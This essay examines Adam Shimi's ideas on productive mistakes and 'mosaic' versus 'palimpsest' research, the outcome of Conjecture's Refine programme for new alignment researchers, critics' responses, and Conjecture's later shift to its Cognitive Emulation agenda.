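The early layers of a palimpsest are almost by definition wrong or incomplete, so they are worth publishing only if wrong or incomplete work can be useful. Shimi (2022) had argued in April that it can, in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers*. He wouldn't have bet on any existing alignment proposal, but he thought the field was making progress, because research usually advances through ideas that fail in informative ways.

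He took the term from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making "many mistakes, mostly in the right direction". Shimura tried to imitate him, but found that good mistakes were difficult to make. Andrew Wiles later proved Fermat's last theorem by way of a conjecture the two friends had formulated. Shimi also mentioned Copernicus, whose theory that the Earth moves round the sun at first predicted observations less accurately than the older system.

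His example from alignment was Eliciting Latent Knowledge, a problem posed by the Alignment Research Center about getting an AI to report what it knows. Shimi disagreed with its constraints, how the center had stated it, and every proposed solution. He valued it anyway, because it had led people to try to solve it or to explain exactly why it was impossible or missed the main difficulty. He recommended asking what an idea could grow into before listing its flaws, as the investor Paul Graham does with unimpressive startups.

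One reader of *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* agreed that many great ideas had looked like garbage at first, but suspected that many bad ideas had too, and asked whether anyone could have told them apart at the time. That reader also pointed out that histories of science celebrate ideas that turned out to solve some important problem, while alignment researchers need to solve one particular problem. Another reader thought the field should also consider that alignment might be impossible, and that a few people should try to prove it. Shimi told this reader privately that he was open to such arguments, and sent him a classic paper on impossibility proofs in distributed computing.

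Shimi expected researchers to understand the basic difficulties of alignment before they generated new ideas, which should exclude some of the garbage, but that requirement doesn't identify which of the remaining ideas deserve attention. People can usually tell that a mistake was productive only after someone has built on it. The concept of a productive mistake is therefore a good reason not to reject an idea for being incomplete, but it doesn't help much in choosing between incomplete ideas.

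Shimi found that he had not followed his own advice. In *Mosaic and Palimpsests* he described his admiration, often mixed with jealousy, for the clean work of Wentworth, Garrabrant and Flint. He had stressed himself trying to finish huge, perfectly structured projects, then found that the pieces didn't fit together. He had treated the bad fit as failure, though it was the most interesting result. The ideas his colleagues used most, including epistemic strategies and epistemological vigilance, had all come from rewriting, and some were successive steps of the same palimpsest.

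This is one person's account of his own work, written before he could know whether changing his habits would help. He counted unbounded atomic optimization among his best ideas but had not yet published it, and he said he could publish it now that he had stopped aiming for mosaics. His post on it appeared 17 days later, a small piece of evidence consistent with his account.

### Does the field favour mosaics?

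Shimi believed that other people also preferred mosaics. Galenson had similarly claimed that art critics quickly celebrate a young artist's sudden breakthrough but may overlook gradual work for decades. *Hidden Genius*, an article published by the University of Chicago, names Auguste Rodin, Alfred Hitchcock, Robert Frost and Irving Berlin among those who waited a long time for full recognition. Shimi wrote that mosaics "just look cooler". He explained the preference in alignment by saying that a mosaic immediately gives its readers a compact way to see the world, while a palimpsest offers vague intuitions and half-finished arguments.

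He thought the preference harmed people who naturally make palimpsests in several ways:

- They feel anxious and inadequate because they think they ought to produce mosaics, and when they publish a palimpsest anyway, the lack of response seems to confirm it.
- Readers judge their work as if it were a mosaic, and attack it for lacking a complete structure or a clear story.
- They drop new ideas and unusual connections early, since these almost never have a neat structure at first.
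- They publish less, so the field loses the discussions that their drafts would have started.

People who make mosaics suffer too, because they get little useful criticism. Readers who take the time to understand a mosaic may absorb it so thoroughly that they stop noticing its assumptions. Others see only the general outline and can't comment in detail. Still others find an assumption ridiculous and deny that the work has any value. Authors often present mosaics with confidence, which makes all of this worse.

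Shimi based his claim of a bias on what he had noticed in himself and the people around him, and on his impression that posts showing work in progress got no more votes or comments on the forums, even though members often encouraged such posts. He offered no measurements. Someone could check his impression by counting votes and comments, but they would have to sort the posts by shape without knowing how popular each one was. Otherwise, the result would have the same weakness as Galenson's.

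The exceptions Shimi granted also weaken his case. He acknowledged that Christiano, his main example of a palimpsest author, is widely read and gets many votes and comments. He also acknowledged that much alignment research grew out of productive disagreement with Yudkowsky's original mosaic, by people who accepted the central problem but rejected or changed key assumptions. So the most prominent author on each list seems to have avoided the neglect that Shimi expected for that kind of work. His examples don't show the bias, though it may still affect less famous people, who can't count on readers to work through a series of drafts.

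Shimi didn't know how to correct the bias. Wentworth had earlier suggested a partial remedy: authors on the Alignment Forum could invite determined attacks on posts they felt sure of, while readers still tolerated incomplete ideas elsewhere. Shimi noted that palimpsests are rarely ready for such an attack. Labelling posts this way would at least reduce misdirected criticism, and it doesn't require agreement about whether the bias exists.

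### Short timelines and small numbers

Shimi ended with a list of open problems. The most urgent was how people who make palimpsests could improve as fast as possible without losing what makes their work good. Galenson's experimental innovators tend to do their best work late in life, and someone who expects AGI within 5 to 15 years can't wait that long.

The answer depends on why experimental work takes so long. Galenson says it does because each innovation needs a lot of trial and error and because the artist builds up skill slowly over a career. Researchers can shorten the trial and error by publishing rougher drafts sooner and getting criticism of each one, as Shimi resolved to do. They can do much less about skill that takes decades to acquire. Hellmanzik's results are mildly encouraging, since she estimates that the Abstract Expressionists, whom Galenson considered experimental, peaked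 at about 30.

Clearer writing would also help, but Shimi observed that most writing advice suits mosaics: have one simple thesis, give it a tidy structure, and keep it short. He wanted techniques that would make a series of revisions easier to follow. He proposed regularly steering palimpsests back towards concrete applications so that they don't get lost in details. Mosaics oversimplify, so their writers should have to confront the complexity they left out.

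He also asked what ratio of mosaics to palimpsests a field with few people should aim for, a question he meant to apply directly to Refine. He gave no number, saying it would depend on the state of the field, the existing work and the difficulty of the problem. A field gains from exploring several sets of assumptions in parallel, but mosaics coexist badly because their assumptions clash. Palimpsests put assumptions in doubt, but they earn little recognition. Taking one in a new direction also often requires extensive knowledge of earlier work, which is a particular difficulty for a small field that depends on newcomers.

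A ratio would be easier to choose if researchers knew whether most innovations in the history of science had been mosaics or palimpsests, but Shimi listed that as an open problem too. If most successful mosaics began as palimpsests, a small field would need to judge when to stop rewriting each idea and start building, rather than recruit two kinds of people in the right proportion.

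## How did this work serve Conjecture's strategy, and what came of it?

The Refine programme tested Shimi's views on method in practice. Conjecture wanted to make many different research bets and expected to run short of people who could lead them, and Shimi thought he could help newcomers find directions that established researchers had missed. Five people took part between August and October 2022, first in France and then at Conjecture's London offices. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the programme, which gave participants a stipend and covered their travel and housing.

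### Why Shimi wanted another programme

In July 2022 Conjecture published Shimi's case for having many more people attack alignment from different angles. He still saw the existing approaches as productive mistakes at best, and he also drew on the history of science. In his reading, the answers to hard questions came from scraps of evidence that many different approaches turned up and that someone might unify at the end, and rarely from one genius who saw past the irrelevant details. One of his sources was *Is Water H2O?*, Hasok Chang's book on how chemists settled what water is made of. That history is a good example of pluralism succeeding, but those chemists had decades to compare their approaches.

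Shimi saw three obstacles for newcomers:

- Most training relied on mentors, who passed on their way of seeing the problem along with their knowledge. Their students then found it hard to explore anything very different.
- Newcomers and recruiters believed in false requirements, such as having to know all earlier work on alignment. Shimi thought the field had more breadth than depth, so a few key ideas were enough.
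- People who started alone got almost no feedback. The Alignment Forum offered little even to established researchers, and most criticism came through personal contacts that a newcomer didn't have.

The best-known alternative was SERI MATS, which teaches newcomers through seminars and pairs them with established alignment researchers. Shimi called this model an accelerated PhD. He thought it worked well for adding people to existing research agendas, but not for producing new agendas.

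Shimi modelled Refine on startup incubators such as Y Combinator. He served as a generalist mentor who would look for value and problems in almost any approach, rather than having specialists supervise work on their own topics. He selected people first for resourcefulness, then for access to unusual ideas, and only then for their understanding of alignment. Two of the five participants already knew the field well, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

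The programme opened with two weeks of reading and debate, followed by ten weeks of generating ideas. A participant proposed an idea and discussed its assumptions, interesting parts and failings with Shimi. If the discussion suggested new directions, the participant pursued them; otherwise, they wrote the idea up and started on another. This was close to a procedure for making palimpsests. Byrnes, Kosoy, Hubinger, Wentworth and another researcher, Ramana Kumar, agreed to judge the work of at least a few participants at the end.

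The design had a weakness that Shimi only partly acknowledged. He wanted to spare newcomers a mentor's assumptions, but the first two weeks consisted largely of his own ideas: productive mistakes, epistemological vigilance, mosaics and palimpsests, and unbounded atomic optimization. He accepted that this would push participants towards what he considered the core questions, but hoped it would still leave them room to innovate. A preparatory reading group did include posts by five researchers who see the problem differently.

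### Zero out of five

Shimi's demanding target was for participants to become researchers with their own radically different agendas, as Wentworth, Christiano and Kosoy had. In November 2022 he reported for Conjecture that none of the five had. Two were pursuing their own research bets, but these didn't differ radically from established approaches. One was still developing a bet. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means bringing people and resources into a field. The last felt they needed more skills before working on alignment directly. Shimi scored this as 0/5 and wrote that the pilot had failed by its original measure.

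Shimi also reported that Refine's participants had become more productive, met many researchers, and published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, some of which excited him. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. Several alignment researchers told Shimi that participants finished with a deep understanding of the problem.

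This evidence is fairly weak. The survey asked five people about a programme that had just paid and housed them, and some had worked in alignment before they arrived. Shimi said he had also received negative feedback from researchers, but he gave the praise more weight because people in the field are usually so critical. The score of zero is also less conclusive than it looks, because Shimi gave it only a few weeks after the programme ended, and by his own account of palimpsests, a new idea may need many rewrites before anyone can see what it is.

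He gave three explanations for missing the target, and described all of them as failures to optimize hard enough for it. One was recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, so the applicants were similar, and he was never going to get a linguist or a sociologist. Another was selection. To work independently straight after the programme, a participant has to want to start on conceptual alignment at once, cope with the emotional and material difficulties, generate ideas, and learn from mistakes. Most participants did well on these traits overall, but each of them needed to improve on at least one.

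The remaining explanation was the teaching. Shimi thought he should have started by helping participants build a detailed model of the alignment problem, through explicit exercises, early attempts to find holes in existing models, and a broad survey of current research. He would then have spent less effort translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

All three explanations are plausible, but one cohort of five can't show which mattered most. The last also reflects a change in Shimi's view. In July, he had warned that early training shapes how people see the problem, and that newcomers overestimated how much they had to read. By November, he thought that anyone who wanted to produce worthwhile research quickly first had to survey existing work broadly. A programme that followed this advice would be more like ordinary training, and might produce more competent researchers with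 less unusual ideas.

Shimi had also come to doubt the goal of creating new researchers. He thought it avoided the hardest part of the problem, finding out what people concretely needed to do to solve alignment, and left that to the next generation. This might be sensible with long timelines, or for someone with no ideas of their own, but he had a plan and a team to pursue it. He also thought he was worse at field-building than almost anyone he knew who did it.

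Shimi's suspicion of indirect targets is in tension with his other project, methodological therapy. As he had described it two months earlier, that project was also indirect, since it left other researchers to solve the problem. In November he described the team's task as working out how to tackle alignment and why it was hard, which is more direct. He didn't explain how the two descriptions fitted together.

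Other programmes had filled much of the gap that had frustrated him. When he conceived Refine, people outside America had no in-person programme to attend, and no programme anywhere spent much time on conceptual alignment. When asked whether someone should build a second Refine, he said the main thing still missing was outreach to people with very different backgrounds. He had also shared his ideas about productive mistakes, and a basic reading list in the history of science, with the organisers of SERI MATS.

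Conjecture, which had started Refine as an alternative to mentorship, went on to host SERI MATS, the leading mentorship programme. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended a grant of $457,380 to Conjecture in October 2022, the month Refine ended, to help run SERI MATS in London. It recommended another $245,000 for the collaboration in April 2023.

### Does the field need more approaches?

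Roman Leventov, a software engineer who writes about alignment, agreed with much of Shimi's account of the field's epistemic difficulties but not with his solution. In *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023), Leventov argued that independent alignment researchers had to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, partly because of these difficulties. He thought the programme's seminars barely covered the subject and asked for more seminars on it. In the discussion below the letter, he objected to Shimi's statement that the field needed "far more" conceptual approaches and put the best number at five to seven, or even fewer.

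Leventov (2023) argued in *For alignment we should simultaneously use multiple theories* that people are too complex for any simple mathematical theory to capture everything they value, so developers should apply several at once. One theory might cover 90% of what people value, a second might raise the total to 95%, and a third to 97%. Leventov said that he had made these numbers up and that nobody could calculate real ones. He considered it very unlikely that all existing theories missed the same thing. If he was right, inventing another theory adds little, and researchers would do more good by developing those that already have scientific support and backing from AI labs.

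This argument against Shimi's kind of pluralism is itself pluralist, but it concerns theories of human values and cognition, which were not Shimi's main worry. A set of theories could describe human values completely and still not explain how to make a powerful AI act on them, or how to stop one that doesn't. Existing approaches might well all leave those questions unanswered.

Ryan Kidd, who directed the programme and debated Leventov in the comments, took a position between Shimi's and Leventov's. He said that his programme taught originality alongside broad knowledge and technical depth, and didn't try to maximise it. But he disagreed with Shimi less than Leventov did, because he saw some chance that the field would need a radically new paradigm. Leventov gave more than 90% probability that existing techniques would make AI systems safe enough to do theoretical research, including alignment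 research, inside the labs under human supervision. Someone that confident has little reason to fund a search for new paradigms. Refine's result slightly supports Leventov's view, since the programme deliberately tried to create new approaches and had not produced one.

### Conjecture's verdict on its first eight months

The day before Shimi published his report on Refine, Leahy, Black, Alfour and their colleague Chris Scammell released a retrospective on Conjecture as a whole. They concluded that most of the company's work had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They credited the epistemology team with clarifying much of the company's strategy and taking on philosophical questions few others were studying. But they added that comparison with others was irrelevant, and that the work had "mostly pointed at the hard problem rather than cut it".

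They were just as hard on nearly everything else:

| Work | What the founders credited | What they found lacking |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | A new way to describe what networks represent, using geometric regions instead of single neurons | Negligible practical use so far |
| Language models as simulators | A popular post that helped sharpen people's intuitions | Experienced researchers didn't find it helpful, and it took months |
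| Epistemology | A clearer strategy for Conjecture | It had identified the hard problem without making headway on it |
| Refine | Better immersion in the field for its participants | No radically different agendas |
| Secrecy policy for dangerous findings | Verbal support from many people and organisations | No other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one |

The founders wanted results that made people exclaim that something really worked. For interpretability, they looked for concrete things that researchers could now do differently. Shimi's team had set itself a similar test by promising to make researchers faster, and it had not yet reported that any researcher had become faster. By that standard the verdict was fair, though eight months is a short time to judge work on the foundations of a field.

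Shimi's report the next day was more hopeful. He wrote that the team had an angle on the problem that was "completely neglected" and looked promising to him and to Conjecture. Both statements can be true, because research can be promising without having achieved anything. But part of his case for continuing was that nobody else was doing the work, and the founders had just dismissed that kind of comparison as a measure of success.

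They announced several changes:

- Conjecture would concentrate on one unifying research agenda. The founders still believed in large portfolios of bets but didn't have the money for one. They were drafting a post on how interpretability, the study of language models, epistemology and research tools would fit together.
- Teams would work in much shorter cycles. The interpretability team said it had learned more in two months of doing this than in the previous six.
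- Researchers would publish sooner, including work that was imperfect or even stupid.
- The company would build products through a separate brand, Lemma Labs. The founders regretted spending months making their research easy for alignment funders to follow.
- It would work on coordination with other AI labs, which it had at first dismissed as unworkable.

In July, Shimi had recommended publishing rough work early for palimpsests. The founders gave other reasons for doing so, that they wanted criticism and that short, unpublished experiments held a lot of useful knowledge. The single agenda weakened his position more, because a company with one agenda needs fewer new ideas from outside it.

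Outside reactions were mostly friendly. Ben Pace of the forum LessWrong liked the distinction between publishing good work and making progress on alignment, and thought Conjecture had turned out more competent than he had expected with 87% probability. He feared products could take three to five years to become profitable and destroy the company's focus. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, agreed that Conjecture hadn't reached the core of alignment and strongly supported faster publication.

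Alex Flint, whose essay Shimi had listed among the mosaics, questioned the shorter cycles. He said that alignment research had been slow and laborious, and that those who made real progress seemed to have spent long periods thinking about the problem. He asked how the teams chose what to do in a two-week sprint. His doubt applied especially to epistemology, where even Shimi's team had taken months to explain how its work would help.

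Two anonymous critics were much harsher in 2023. They thought that all of Conjecture's public research combined would fall short of a workshop paper. They also found many of the posts difficult to understand or evaluate, although the founders had regretted polishing them too much. Conjecture replied that it had already admitted its output was weak, but called the critique a hit piece that ignored its current direction. A commenter defended the company, arguing that research aimed at rare, large successes usually produces few visible results early on. The critics answered that $10 million and a team of twenty were a lot to devote to speculation.

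### Cognitive Emulation

*Cognitive Emulation* (February 2023) set out Conjecture's new direction, a plan called CoEm to build AI whose abilities people can predict and limit. The company did not expect such systems to be fully aligned, but considered them a simpler and useful step towards alignment. They would reproduce the steps of human reasoning, so that an AI would be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". Developers would use as little computation as possible that nobody understands, and keep track of where they used it. Conjecture called such computation "Magic" and counted most modern machine learning as an example.

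They proposed testing whether someone had really built CoEms by substituting the systems for the humans in any scheme that relies on humans. If the scheme still works in much the same way, the systems are probably CoEms. They conceded that a malicious or careless user could still do great harm, and that this was a slower path to AGI.

Shimi wanted epistemology to come first, to help solve alignment. In the CoEm plan, developers first build safe, limited systems, which then help people by "vastly accelerating the progress on epistemology" and on more formal solutions for superhuman AI.

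One of Shimi's ideas does resemble the new agenda. He had accepted that when there is no known limit on what an AI can do, one response is to enforce one, and CoEm is an attempt to do that. Conjecture claimed no credit for the underlying ideas and named several people and groups with similar proposals, including Wentworth and Christiano. It didn't mention Shimi's argument, so the resemblance may come from shared discussions or only from a common view of the danger.

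Several readers of *Cognitive Emulation* on LessWrong asked for a concrete research path, but Conjecture had largely withheld details to avoid helping other developers. One reader thought other developers would build ordinary AGI first because a CoEm would be harder to build. Another now expected less of the company because interpretability results could be useful to other groups, whereas CoEm would matter only if Conjecture succeeded spectacularly. In reply, a reader praised the plan for being "not obviously bad, and really different from other approaches". Shimi had looked for much the same quality in Refine's participants, but Conjecture had since given up on collecting unusual agendas and staked its future on one of its own.

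Leahy later dated the first ideas for CoEm to the late summer of 2022, when Refine was still running. In February 2024 he wrote that Conjecture was "all in" on it, after a phase of broad exploration and many months of dead ends. His examples of what the company had tried included interpretability, prosaic methods, simulators and cyborgism (using language models to extend a researcher's own thinking), but he did not mention epistemology. By then CoEm was also a commercial plan. Engineers would split a task into small steps, combine language models with ordinary software to perform each step reliably, and sell the result to businesses.

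In December 2024 Leahy and Alfour published a roadmap in which Conjecture treated AI as a software problem. They wanted to build "cognitive software", programs for tasks that someone could write down on a sheet of paper and hand to an intern. They argued partly from how people gain knowledge. In most sciences, they wrote, people experiment with something small, come to understand it, and then use that understanding to build something large and reliable. AI developers can skip the middle step, because a model trained on more data gains abilities that nobody has to understand. Leahy and Alfour concluded that engineers should build simple parts that they can test separately. The same month, Conjecture published tutorials for Tactics, its tool for making AI applications, including one on writing a text-based game.

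Shimi continued to work with the founders after the change of agenda. In 2024 he, Leahy, Alfour and others co-wrote The Compendium, a long explanation for general readers of why advanced AI could cause human extinction.

In November 2026, Conjecture's research page, *Ensuring a good future with advanced AI systems*, still gave CoEm as the company's agenda, and its newest article was from December 2024. The page still listed Shimi's posts on Refine and on unbounded atomic optimization under alignment.
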